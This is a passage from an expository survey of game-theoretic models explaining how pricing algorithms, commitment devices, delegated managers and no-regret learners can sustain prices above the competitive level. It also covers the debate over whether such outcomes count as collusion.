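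Ederer points out that many real pricing algorithms keep experimenting because their markets keep changing, so a firm might not know its rival's rule when it comes to revise its own. Lamba and Zhuk reply that more experimentation would make learning easier, although it would also make the model intractable. Their reply works when a firm runs extra tests on a fixed rule, but less well when the rival's algorithm is also experimenting. A firm that sees its rival charge p_M can't tell an offer from a random trial without repeating the test, and if the rival's algorithm learns from those repetitions, there is no fixed rule to discover.

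Later work on learning algorithms suggests that the objection matters. In Lamba and Zhuk's model, random and separate revision times help to produce high prices. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, simulated two firms whose algorithms learn by trial and error, and found that updating prices at random, separate times hampers collusion. The two results are compatible because the simulated firms keep a price fixed between updates, while firms in Lamba and Zhuk's model keep a rule fixed, and that rule keeps responding.

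*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) also adds a stage in which designers choose their algorithms, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. When rival designers set the parameters of learning algorithms competitively, prices end up close to the competitive level, and highly collusive prices would require the designers to coordinate. The difference may arise because a rival cannot read and accept a learning algorithm's parameters as it could an offer.

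High prices can also arise without readable rules. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) simulates two firms that care only about immediate profit, each of which keeps revising its estimate of how the other responds. Their prices still sometimes move away from the one-shot Nash equilibrium.

### More than two firms

All the proofs about revisable rules concern two firms. Lamba and Zhuk leave larger markets to future work, and extending the free offer to them is not straightforward. Suppose three firms, A, B and C, all charge p_C, and each firm's rule can depend on both rivals' current prices.

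With three firms, tit-for-tat must specify which rival's price to copy. Suppose all three start at p_C, and A and B each copy the lower of their rivals' prices. If C raises its price to p_M, A and B stay at p_C because each still sees the other there. If A and B copy the higher price instead, they follow C up to p_M. But C can then return to p_C and profit by undercutting them, since A and B each still see the other at p_M and stay there.

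Firms could solve this by copying in a ring, with A following C, B following A and C following B. Any one of them could then lead the others to a higher price, and an undercut would spread to all three. The two-firm proof does not show that firms would find such an arrangement, since each would have to pick the right rival to follow.

The evidence on larger markets comes from simulations. Calvano and colleagues find that collusion between learning algorithms weakens as firms are added but is still substantial with three or four. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing* reports that simple rule-based algorithms can raise prices with up to five sellers, where collusion between learning algorithms alone typically fails. High prices are possible with more than two firms, but no theorem yet shows that they are unavoidable.

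## Proofs where both firms commit once and cannot revise

When firms can revise their pricing rules, each has to keep its rule for a while before its rival can respond. To see whether commitment can lead to high prices without that response, suppose that both firms choose a rule at the same time and keep it forever. Lamba and Zhuk note that most earlier work on automata in repeated games uses this timing.

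### Four rules, chosen once

The firms choose among the same four rules as before. Neither sees the other's rule before choosing, so each must also pick its own starting price, which matters for tit-for-tat. The table gives A's long-run average profit per customer, based on the profits of 2, 0, 3 and 1.

| A's choice | B: always high | B: always low | B: tit-for-tat from p_M | B: tit-for-tat from p_C |
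|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always high** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Always low** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Tit-for-tat from p_M** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Tit-for-tat from p_C** | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

The table omits reverse tit-for-tat, which can't be part of an equilibrium because the best reply to it earns the rival 3 and leaves the firm using it with 0.

If both firms choose tit-for-tat and start at p_M, each earns an average of 2, and neither can earn a higher average with any other sequence of prices. For example, if A alternated between undercutting and charging p_M, it would earn 3 and 0 in turn, an average of 1.5.

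Commitment adds a high-price equilibrium, but both firms choosing always low is still a Nash equilibrium, because no rule earns more than 1 against a rival that charges p_C forever. A could choose tit-for-tat instead without reducing its long-run profit, but B has already made its only choice and cannot change its rule in response.

A little doubt about B's choice can move A away from the low-price equilibrium, depending on which other rule A thinks B is more likely to have chosen. If B has chosen tit-for-tat from p_M, A gains 1 by choosing the same rule instead of always low. If B has chosen always high, A loses 1 by making that switch, because tit-for-tat does not undercut B. With price-matching guarantees, by contrast, any chance of a high posted price favoured posting p_M.

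### Programs that read each other's text

A rule that copies prices needs time to work, but Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, achieves something similar in a game played only once. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program and chooses the player's action. Tennenholtz takes this idea from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

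In the pricing game, both firms could submit a program that charges p_M if the rival's program has identical text, and p_C otherwise. Both then charge p_M and earn 2. If A submits anything else, B's program charges p_C, and A earns at most 1. This pair of programs is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which firms choose programs.

The same method supports many other outcomes. For each player, Tennenholtz's general program specifies a target action, which may be random, and a punishment. If everyone submits this program, they all play their target actions. If one player's text differs, the others' programs carry out the punishment that holds that player's payoff as low as possible. Program equilibria can therefore deliver any payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force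 on it.

To see how wide this range is, suppose A charges p_M with probability a and B with probability b. With profits of 2, 0, 3 and 1, their expected profits are

A: 1 + 2b − a, and B: 1 + 2a − b.

If A charges p_M half the time and B always charges it, A earns 2.5 on average and B earns 1. This is also a program equilibrium, because B would earn no more than 1 if it deviated.

The competitive price remains an equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that any Nash equilibrium of the original game in which players do not randomise is also a program equilibrium, because each player can submit a program that ignores its input and always takes its equilibrium action. If B's program always charges p_C, A can earn at most 1, whatever program it submits.

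A practical weakness of Tennenholtz's program is that it charges p_C if the rival's text has even one extra space. Duclaux and colleagues discuss a program, due to Andrew Critch and colleagues, that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program both cooperate, rather than wait for each other forever, if they can search for long enough proofs.

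*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses simulation instead of proof. In pricing terms, the program charges p_M with a small probability ε and otherwise does whatever the rival's program would do against it. Two such programs would simulate each other endlessly without the ε, which ensures that each chain of simulations eventually ends at p_M, the price both firms then copy. A rival that always charges p_C earns 1 + 2ε against this program, so two firms using it have no reason to leave p_M if ε is below 1/2.

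With more than two firms, this method can fail because the simulations multiply. If a program simulates each of two rivals with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) compares to a hydra. Even with two firms, Oesterheld's programs reach fewer outcomes than Tennenholtz's.

None of these programs displaces a rival that always charges p_C. Against such a rival, Oesterheld's program earns 1 − ε, slightly less than charging p_C would.

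Prisoner's dilemma experiments by Duclaux and colleagues give some evidence on which equilibrium might emerge. The experiments varied how much information each program had about the other. More transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount selected by replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more become more common over time. This process is a kind of revision, so the result doesn't show that a single choice of program would lead to cooperation.

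### The commitment folk theorem

Conditional promises can contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two retailers that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting each commitment depend on the rival's commitment, not on the resulting price. Each advertisement must then specify a price for every advertisement the rival could place.

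They illustrate the idea with a divorcing couple who can hire flexible or tough lawyers. In the pricing version, a tough agent always charges p_C, while a flexible agent charges p_M if the rival also has a flexible agent and p_C otherwise. A firm can also set its price itself, but then the rival's agent can't react to which price it sets. A's profits are as follows.

| A's choice | B: flexible agent | B: tough agent | B sets p_M itself | B sets p_C itself |
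|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible agent** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Tough agent** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Sets p_M itself** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Sets p_C itself** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Hiring a flexible agent weakly dominates every other choice, and both firms doing so is an equilibrium at p_M. Both hiring tough agents is still an equilibrium. The argument for dismissing it, that it uses weakly dominated choices, depends on the short list of agents. Suppose the firms could also hire an agent that charges p_M only when it faces a tough agent. Against that agent, a tough agent earns 3 and a flexible one earns 1, so hiring a flexible agent no longer weakly dominates hiring a tough one.

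The general theorem uses a different set of commitments. Each firm submits a number between 0 and 1, a fall-back price, and a joint plan that assigns a probability to each pair of prices. If the firms submit the same plan, a fixed procedure adds their numbers, keeps the part after the decimal point, and uses it to draw a price pair from the plan. If the plans differ, each firm charges its fall-back price.

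For example, the plan might let each firm undercut the other with probability 1/2, so that each expects to earn 1.5. If A's number is 0.7 and B's is 0.6, the draw is the fractional part of their sum, 0.3. Draws below 0.5 could mean that A undercuts. As long as B picks its number uniformly at random, the draw is also uniform whatever number A picks, so A can't change the odds. If A submits a different plan, B charges p_C, and A earns at most 1.

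Kalai and colleagues prove that every two-player game with finitely many actions has a single set of such commitments whose equilibria deliver every feasible combination of expected payoffs that gives each player at least what it can secure. In the two-price game this adds nothing to Tennenholtz's result, because independent randomising already reaches every feasible combination. It matters in games where the players need to coordinate their random choices. In one of the paper's examples, each player earns 2 if both fight and 0 if both give way, while a lone fighter earns 10 and leaves the other with 0. A joint lottery over who fights gives each player an expected payoff of 5, but independent randomising can give both players at most 3.125 each.

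The competitive outcome remains an equilibrium partly because Kalai and colleagues want commitment to be voluntary, so each player can refuse to commit and just choose an action. If B refuses and charges p_C, A can do no better than charge p_C too. They also acknowledge that players need a lot of coordination to settle on one equilibrium among so many. They compare the problem to two people in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a deal takes effect only if both sign the same one. They think talking would help, but the theorem gives neither person a reason to pick one contract over another.

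### Managers as commitments

Economists studied a similar commitment, made through managers, before anyone wrote about pricing software. An owner can hire a manager on a contract that rewards something other than profit, and a rival that knows the contract will expect the manager to act accordingly. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) find that the direction of the effect depends on whether firms choose quantities or prices. When firms choose quantities, owners reward managers for producing more than would maximise profit. When firms with differentiated products choose prices, owners pay managers less than the marginal profit from a sale, so the managers are less eager to cut prices.

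In the earlier market, buyers want 12 − p units and each unit costs 2 to make. If the firms compete in quantities without managers, the price is about 5.33 and each firm earns 11.1. A formula in Polo and Tedeschi's *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* implies that with managers, each firm makes 4 units, the price falls to 4 and each firm earns only 8. Each owner wants an aggressive manager so that the rival will produce less, but when both owners have one, both firms produce more.

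In the earlier linear-demand example, in which firms set prices, the competitive price is 4 and the monopoly price is 6. Suppose each owner can pay its manager as if every unit had some extra cost, and both managers see both contracts before setting prices. A manager who maximises the firm's own profit raises its price by 1/4 when the rival raises its price by 1. Each owner therefore has a reason to make its manager charge a little more than 4, because the other manager will then also raise its price, though by less. In equilibrium, both contracts include an imaginary cost of about 0.55 per unit, and both managers charge about 4.36. Each firm earns 8.33, compared with 8 at the competitive price and 9 at the monopoly price.

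The only equilibrium in this example is not the competitive price, even though the owners commit once and at the same time. This result depends on which contracts are available. An owner can make its manager charge more or less, but can't stop the manager from reacting to the rival's price. If an owner could tell its manager to charge 4 whatever happens, the other owner's best choice would be to charge 4 too, and the competitive price would be an equilibrium again.

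Polo and Tedeschi argue that these models have a unique equilibrium because they strongly restrict contracts. In the quantity model, a contract based only on the firm's own revenue and costs can shift a manager's responses up or down, but it can't change how strongly the manager responds to the rival. If pay can also depend on the rival's profit, owners can control the strength of the response as well, and many outcomes become equilibria. Polo and Tedeschi prove that every individually rational outcome is possible when contracts are unrestricted and both sides can see them.

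*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that every Pareto-optimal outcome "can become the unique" subgame perfect equilibrium of a delegation game. Because this holds for every such outcome, each one requires a different game. When firms have many prices to choose from, Pareto-optimal outcomes include the monopoly price and unequal prices that favour one firm. The theorem shows that owners can secure a good outcome once they have somehow settled on it.

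In the linear-demand example, the monopoly outcome also requires managers who match any change in price one for one, as tit-for-tat does. Otherwise an owner would want to move away from 6. When both managers match this way, any common price is consistent with both of their responses, so the contracts don't determine which one they charge. Tajika (2019), in *Regular Equilibria and Negative Welfare Implications in Delegation Games*, considers only equilibria in which the reaction functions determine a locally unique outcome. In two-player games where the players' interests conflict, none of these equilibria is efficient for the players. Commitments that exclude this ambiguity can raise prices, as the managers at 4.36 do, but not to the monopoly level.

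### Contracts the rival cannot see

All of this assumes that the rival knows the contract. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concludes that a secret contract can't serve as a commitment if two conditions hold. The owner and the manager must have the same preferences over income and effort. It must also be common knowledge that some contract solves the ordinary problems between them, such as getting the manager to work hard.

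Polo and Tedeschi's explanation is that B's manager can't respond if A secretly changes its own manager's contract. A therefore treats B's price as fixed and wants its manager to choose the ordinary best reply. In the example with prices of about 4.36, if A secretly dropped the imaginary cost, its manager would charge 4.09 and A's profit would rise from 8.33 to 8.37. The gain is tiny, but B can work out that A has this incentive, and B has the same one. The competitive prices are the only ones at which neither owner wants to make a secret change. A public contract has the same problem if the owner can renegotiate it in secret.

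Katz adds that the two conditions typically fail in practice. A contract may contain terms the owner needs for other reasons, such as sharing risk, and those terms can also credibly commit the manager. Polo and Tedeschi find that if secret payments to the manager waste some money, and larger payments waste more, owners can design contracts that neither side would renegotiate, even when the waste is very small. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also describe situations in which secret delegation helps, depending among other things on whether the players meet repeatedly and how likely the rival is to find out.

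With pricing software, unlike with a manager's contract, a rival can work out a simple rule by testing it, because the prices are public even though the code may be secret. This is useful only if the rival can still change its own rule afterwards.

### Choosing only how fast to learn

In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026), each firm commits to a learning rate, which is much simpler than a rule. The firm chooses this rate once, at the start, and its algorithm then adjusts the probability of charging p_M in whatever direction raises the firm's current profit. Since p_C is dominant, both probabilities fall until both firms charge p_C for good. The firms can affect only how long this takes.

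In their main example, each firm earns 8 if both charge p_M and −1 if both charge p_C, while an undercutter earns 9 and leaves its rival with −3. Undercutting a high-price rival therefore gains 1, and charging p_C instead of p_M against a low-price rival gains 2. If firm 1 charges p_M with probability x, firm 2 does so with probability y, and their learning rates are γ₁ and γ₂, the probabilities change at the rates

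dx/dt = −(γ₁/2)(2 − y) and dy/dt = −(γ₂/2)(2 − x).

If firm 1 learns faster, its x falls sooner, which makes 2 − x larger, so firm 2's probability falls faster too. Firm 1 gets to p_C earlier but has less time to profit from a rival that still charges p_M. Firm 1's best learning rate is about 0.91 when both firms start with a probability of 0.9, the discount rate is 1, and firm 2's learning rate is 1.

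Firm 2 would then want to slow down as well. When both firms choose optimally, each picks a rate of about 0.479. At that rate, each firm's discounted average profit is about 4.3, compared with 2.5 if both had chosen 1. The equilibrium rate is proportional to the discount rate, so patient firms learn more slowly. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the firms in this example would take about 50 years to reach p_C.

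Slow learning raises a firm's profit only if the firm gains less by undercutting a high-price rival than by charging p_C against a low-price one. If undercutting gains it at least as much, Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that each firm always wants to learn faster, so no equilibrium exists unless something limits the speed. The game with profits of 2, 0, 3 and 1 is the boundary case, since both gains are 1. Firm 1's expected profit there is 1 + 2y − x, and x doesn't affect how fast y falls, so firm 1 should reduce x to zero as quickly as it can.

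This comparison of gains is the same as the condition y > x for the two profit ratios in Lamba and Zhuk's model, which holds for both linear and discrete-choice demand. An equilibrium with slow learning also requires that a firm charging p_C lose enough when its rival drops from p_M to p_C. In the main example it loses 10, five times the gain from charging p_C against a low-price rival. Given that example's ratio between the two gains, an equation in the proof implies that this multiple must be above about 3.7. The linear-demand example with prices of 4 and 6 falls short, with a multiple of only 1. The discrete-choice example with prices of 4 and 8 also falls short, with a multiple of about 1.4 when it would need about 1.6. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues suggest that the conditions fit markets with loyal customers, limited capacity or tipping points.

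The model's result also depends on prices starting high. Firms that start at the competitive price, p_C, stay there at any learning rate, so committing to learn slowly can delay the move to p_C but can't lead firms away from it.

### Adding one answer

To see the effect of letting B respond to A, suppose each firm in the two-price game still chooses only once, but B may see A's choice before making its own. If the firms choose rules, B can also set the starting prices, as a firm revising its rule can in Lamba and Zhuk's model. The table gives the lasting prices when firms do not randomise.

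| Each firm chooses | B chooses without seeing A's choice | B sees A's choice first |
|---|---|---|
| **A price** | p_C | p_C |
| **One of the four rules** | p_C or p_M | p_M |

When the firms choose prices, B undercuts or matches A's price, so A charges p_C. When they choose rules and B can read A's rule, A chooses tit-for-tat, because B's best response puts both firms at p_M and every other rule would leave A with a payoff of 1 or less. If B chooses later but can't see A's rule, it faces the same decision as if both firms had chosen at the same time, so both choosing always low is again an equilibrium.

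With these two prices, p_C therefore stops being an equilibrium only if one firm uses a rule that depends on its rival's price, and the rival can read that rule and then respond. In the revision models, both firms get repeated chances to respond, at random times, so neither has to agree to go first.

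## Proofs where only one firm is committed, and whether the result is collusion

Several other models bind only one firm, and some don't require its rival to read a rule before responding. In the oldest, the rival suspects that the firm might be bound.

### A small chance of tit-for-tat

When both firms know which round is the last, they charge p_C in every round. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) makes one change to this game. B believes there is a small probability q that A can play only tit-for-tat. Otherwise, A chooses its prices to maximize its total profit. A knows which is true, and neither firm discounts the future.

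Suppose firm B has just charged p_M. If firm A could play only tit-for-tat, it would now charge p_M too, so if A charges p_C, B learns that A is free to choose its price. By the usual reasoning back from the last round, both firms then charge p_C until the end. If A copies B instead, B remains unsure whether A is committed to tit-for-tat, and that doubt is worth more when more rounds remain.

The proof compares these two choices. The profits are 2, 0, 3 and 1. Each firm's gain is its profit minus the 1 per round it would earn at p_C, and n is the number of rounds left.

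1. If B charged p_M last time, it can keep charging p_M until A undercuts it, and then charge p_C for good. This gains B 1 per round if A can play only tit-for-tat, and loses it at most 1 in total if A is free. B can therefore expect to gain at least qn − 1. If B charged p_C last time, A will answer with p_C, so B must first give up 1 to win A back, and the minimum falls to q(n − 1) − 2.
2. A firm that copies its rival never finishes more than 3 behind it. A free A can therefore expect at least q(n − 1) − 5 by copying B.
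3. If A undercuts B, it gains at most 2 now and nothing later. If it copies B, it loses at most 1 now and can expect at least q(n − 2) − 5 from the remaining rounds. Copying is better whenever n is greater than 8/q + 2.

With q = 0.1, a free A copies B until 82 rounds are left. Before then, each round in which B charges p_C lowers B's total profit by 1, because A copies it. B can recover these losses only in the last 82 rounds, and Kreps and colleagues show that it therefore charges p_C in at most 92 earlier rounds. A copies each of them once, so the number of rounds in which either firm charges p_C is at most 82 + 2 × 92 = 266. The general limit for these profits is 26/q + 6 rounds, regardless of the game's length. With q = 0.1, both firms therefore charge p_M in at least 97% of the rounds in a 10,000-round game.

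This holds in every sequential equilibrium, a refinement of subgame perfect equilibrium for games in which players have beliefs about each other. If the game is longer than the limit, always charging p_C is not an equilibrium outcome. The limit is loose. In one case where B is almost sure that A can play only tit-for-tat, the method allows low prices in about the last ten rounds, while Kreps and colleagues would expect them only in the last round.

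The price can stay high even when B knows that A is free, provided A isn't sure that B knows. A then copies B in the hope of fooling it, and B acts as if fooled because it profits too. The high price lasts as long as A's freedom is not common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when both firms know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

The result depends heavily on the kind of doubt, however. In a second model, each firm thinks the other might prefer p_M when both charge it. Lasting high prices are then possible, but charging p_C throughout is an equilibrium again. If only one firm has this doubt, charging p_C throughout is the only equilibrium. This fits Fudenberg and Maskin's later finding that one can recover the whole set of equilibria by varying the kind of irrationality. The advantage of tit-for-tat is that it rewards a rival for raising its price, and a firm known to use price-matching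 software gives its rival some reason to suspect that it plays tit-for-tat. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tested the model directly in the laboratory and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well.

The proof also needs a known last round, which fixes the price at p_C once A has revealed that it is not committed. In a game with no known end, the firms could keep charging p_M, or almost any other price, after B learned this.

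### A firm that reacts faster

A firm can also be committed because it is slow to change its price. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019; published in *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2023), Brown and MacKay study two firms that change prices at different speeds, a pattern they found among large online retailers. Suppose B sets its price once a week, while A can change its price during the week.

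A has no reason to do anything except charge its best reply to B's current price. B knows this, so it chooses the price p that maximises

(1 − α) × π(p, a) + α × π(p, R(p)),

where a is A's price at the start of the week, R(p) is A's best reply to p, and α is the share of the week's profit that comes after A has reacted. If α is 0, the firms in effect set prices simultaneously. If α is 1, B sets its price first and A follows before anyone buys.

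In their example, production is free and each firm sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. If firm B charges p, firm A's best reply is (1 + p)/2, so A raises its price by half of any increase in B's.

| α | B's price | A's price | B's profit | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

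Both firms charge more than the competitive price of 1, and the faster firm charges less and earns more profit than the slower one. Brown and MacKay prove that both prices rise whenever the products are substitutes and each firm's best reply to a higher price is to raise its own. The equilibrium is the only Markov perfect one in which firms don't randomise.

This doesn't work in the two-price game, where p_C is A's best reply to either price B sets. If B raised its price, A would undercut it all week. Speed alone raises prices only when A can choose a price between p_C and p_M.

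B would earn less if it bought software as fast as A's. When both firms can change prices equally often, they are back to simultaneous pricing and earn 1 each, which is 0.08 less than B earns as the slower firm when α is 1/2. A difference in speed can therefore last even if the technology is free.

Brown and MacKay also let both firms adopt rules that react to each other's prices. They show that the competitive price can't result if either firm's rule depends on its rival's price, because the rival then has the same reason to go above p_C that B has here. Two firms that always charge p_C, whatever the other charges, are still in equilibrium, as they were when firms chose once among four rules.

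### A fast algorithm with a fixed rule

In the weekly example, A reacts quickly but isn't bound to any plan. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay 2025, revised 2026) gives A both speed and a rule that it can seldom change. It also assumes that B cares only about its current-period profit. In the standard repeated game, a firm like this would always undercut a high price, so collusion would be impossible.

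The two-price game shows how A can still keep B at p_M. A's rule charges p_M at the start of each period and drops to p_C as soon as it detects that B has undercut it. B can't change its price until the next period. If B charges p_M it earns 2, and if it undercuts it earns

(1 − α) × 3 + α × 1 = 3 − 2α.

B therefore charges p_M if α is at least 1/2. This is the condition for grim trigger with α in place of δ. But B doesn't have to value the future at all, because A responds while B's price is still in force.

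A has to be committed because, when B charges p_M, A would earn more in that period by undercutting B. Let g be the weight A gives to profit in the next period, multiplied by the probability that A still can't change its rule by then. For as long as the rule lasts, keeping to it is worth 2/(1 − g) to A, while a rule that undercuts once and then always charges p_C is worth 3 + g/(1 − g). Keeping to the original rule is at least as profitable if g is at least 1/2.

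Under these conditions, prices can't settle at the low price, p_C. If both firms are charging p_C and A adopts the rule, A loses 1 − α in the current period because it charges p_M until it can react. B then charges p_M from the next period on, and A gains 1 per period. When α and g are both above 1/2, this gain is larger than the loss, so prices can settle only at p_M.

With more prices to choose from, A can pick a different target for each firm. Let a and b be the targets for A and B, and let b₀ be the price B is charging when A writes its rule. A maximises

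(1 − α) × π_A(a, b₀) + α × π_A(σ(b₀), b₀) + [g/(1 − g)] × π_A(a, b),

where σ(b₀) is the price to which A's rule switches after seeing b₀. The first two terms are A's profit in the current period and the last is its profit in later ones. B must also be willing to charge b, which requires

π_B(b, a) ≥ (1 − α) × π_B(p, a) + α × π_B(p, R(p)) for every other price p.

The right-hand side is what B earns at p if A starts the period at a and then switches to its best reply.

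Brown and MacKay work this out for a market where production costs nothing and each firm sells 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price. The competitive price is 1. The monopoly price is 2, and each firm earns 1 when both charge it. The table shows the outcome for different kinds of algorithm, at the extremes of instant reaction and near-permanent commitment.

| What A's algorithm provides | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
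|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Speed and commitment | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |

Either feature alone raises prices a little, but the two together roughly double them, and firm A takes almost all of the gain. Firm B charges more than the monopoly price because A's rule makes every other price less profitable for B.

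| B charges | A's rule charges | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 1.93 | 0.76 |
| 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 1.50 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A chose the targets so that B earns exactly as much at 2.15 as at 1.14, its best alternative. A higher price for B sends customers to A, so A sets B's target as high as B will accept. Together the firms earn slightly less than they would if both charged 2, and their customers are also worse off than under full monopoly pricing.

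The equilibrium is unique if B maximises only its current profit, A responds to any departure with its ordinary best reply, and each firm's profit has a single peak in its own price. If B cares about the future, the same prices are still an equilibrium, but there may be others in which both firms react to past prices. There can also be more equilibria if A may choose other punishments. A rule that drops A's price to cost would push B's price even higher. If the firms are alike, a rule that instantly matches B's price leads only to the monopoly price, because B then picks the price that both will charge.

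In this example, B has to know A's rule quite precisely, since A would also punish a price of 2.14. Brown and MacKay therefore also consider a B that knows nothing about A and keeps moving its price in whichever direction has been raising its profit. A smooth rule works better against such a rival. In the same market, with instant reaction, A's best rule of this kind always charges 12/13 of B's price. B's profit then keeps rising until its price reaches 1.73, where A charges 1.60. B earns 0.87 and A earns 1.07, both more than at the competitive price.

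The effect weakens slowly as the number of rivals grows. Against ten slower rivals, one algorithm with full speed and commitment still raises prices to 18% above the competitive level. These calculations assume a particular kind of demand. MacKay also told Gelman (2026), in *What's 'algorithmic coercion,' and why is it making things we buy more*, that the research had not covered which companies use the practice.

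### High prices without threats

The coercive rule contains an obvious threat, which a regulator could look for and forbid. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that forbidding such threats would not be enough to keep prices low. In its model, A uses a standard kind of learning algorithm, and B picks its price at random each round, regardless of what A does.

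A's algorithm is a no-regret learner. Regret is the difference between what the algorithm earned and what it would have earned with the best single price, chosen in hindsight. If A charged p₁, p₂, … and B charged q₁, q₂, …, A's regret after T rounds is

max over p of [π(p, q₁) + … + π(p, q_T)] − [π(p₁, q₁) + … + π(p_T, q_T)].

An algorithm has no regret if this amount divided by T shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the rival does. Simple methods achieve this by gradually shifting towards the prices that would have earned the most so far. The requirement is modest, and few people would find a seller that meets it suspicious.

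To see what B can do with such a rival, suppose the firms sell identical goods and production is free. Each firm charges a whole-number price from 1 to 10, and customers buy one unit per round from the cheaper firm. If the prices tie, the firms split the sale. The monopoly price is 10, and competition in a single round would bring the price down to 1 or 2. Suppose also that B tosses a coin every round and charges 10 for heads and 5 for tails.

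| A's price | A earns if B charges 10 | A earns if B charges 5 | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A's best price is 9, so a no-regret learner ends up charging 9 nearly all the time. It loses every sale when B charges 5, but charging less than 5 to win those sales would earn it less overall. A earns an average of 4.5 and B earns 2.5, so customers pay 7 on average.

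If B tried to do better by always charging 8, it would sell every unit until A learned to charge 7. B would then have to cut its price again, and prices would keep falling. The coin keeps the price up because A never finds a low price worth charging.

B doesn't need to choose its probabilities carefully. If it picks each price equally often, A's best price is 5, and customers pay an average of 4. When the gaps between prices are very small, A's best reply to this random pricing is half the monopoly price. B then earns about 1/8 of the monopoly revenue and A earns about 1/4, while under competition both would earn almost nothing.

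The general theorem covers every strategy that earns B at least as much as picking prices at random. Both firms then earn at least a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue, however fine the price list. For A, the argument is as follows. If the monopoly revenue is 1 and B averages c per round, B must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds. By charging c/2 throughout, A would have won at least half the sales in those rounds and earned at least c²/8. Since A has no regret, it earns at least about that much.

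The proof guarantees B only about 1% of the monopoly revenue, and squaring makes A's guarantee far smaller. Both firms earn much more when B chooses its best fixed mix, and on a fine price list we can calculate how much. Let the monopoly price be 1, and let B charge more than p with probability c/p, for every p between c and 1. A then earns p × c/p = c at every price in this range. If B puts slightly more weight near the top, A settles just below 1. B makes the sale whenever it charges less than that, and its average revenue is c × ln(1/c). This is highest at c = 1/e, or about 0.37, where both firms earn about 0.37 and customers pay about 74% of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same values numerically for price lists of up to 200 prices.

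It is possible that neither firm would want to change its algorithm, but only if A uses a stricter kind of learner, one with no swap regret. Such a learner also couldn't have earned more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. Against it, B's best strategy of all possible algorithms is close to a fixed mix of prices. Against that fixed mix, A can't do noticeably better than learn the best reply. The pair is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium, even if both firms choose their algorithms at the same time. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that the stricter learner matters because many ordinary no-regret learners react to long averages of past results, so a rival can exploit them by changing its behaviour halfway through.

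The result depends on B not using the same kind of learner as A. If both firms use learners without swap regret, or both use the common learners that follow past averages, prices fall to the competitive level. The result also takes A's choice of learner as given. It is still an equilibrium for both firms to always charge the competitive price.

### Is it collusion?

The paper's title calls this collusion, but economists have mostly used the word more narrowly. Calvano and colleagues, following the economist Joseph Harrington, require rewards and punishments, and attribute high prices without them to somebody's failure to optimise. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point out that in their equilibrium both firms are optimising and neither is making threats. They suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to include such cases.

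Hartline (2026) rejects this in a February note, *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*. He calls B's coin non-competitive, but says that A is only learning the best reply to the demand it faces, as any good pricing algorithm should. He argues that collusion requires both parties to be complicit, so a firm must always be able to do something that counts as not colluding. It is hard to see what that would be if learning the best reply doesn't count.

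That argument seems right about A's algorithm, but it applies less well to A's owner. The owner might have chosen the algorithm expecting B to respond with high prices, and might keep it because profits are good. Nobody could tell this from the prices, which would be the same if the owner had not known about B.

Brown and MacKay also do not call their results collusion. They attribute the higher prices in their first model to "non-collusive mechanisms", and they describe the outcome of the second as coercion, because one firm imposes it on a rival that is unable to collude. The second model is hard to classify under the reward-and-punishment definition, because A's rule punishes B for undercutting, but B punishes nobody and only maximises its current profit. Hartline's requirement that both firms be complicit would exclude this model.

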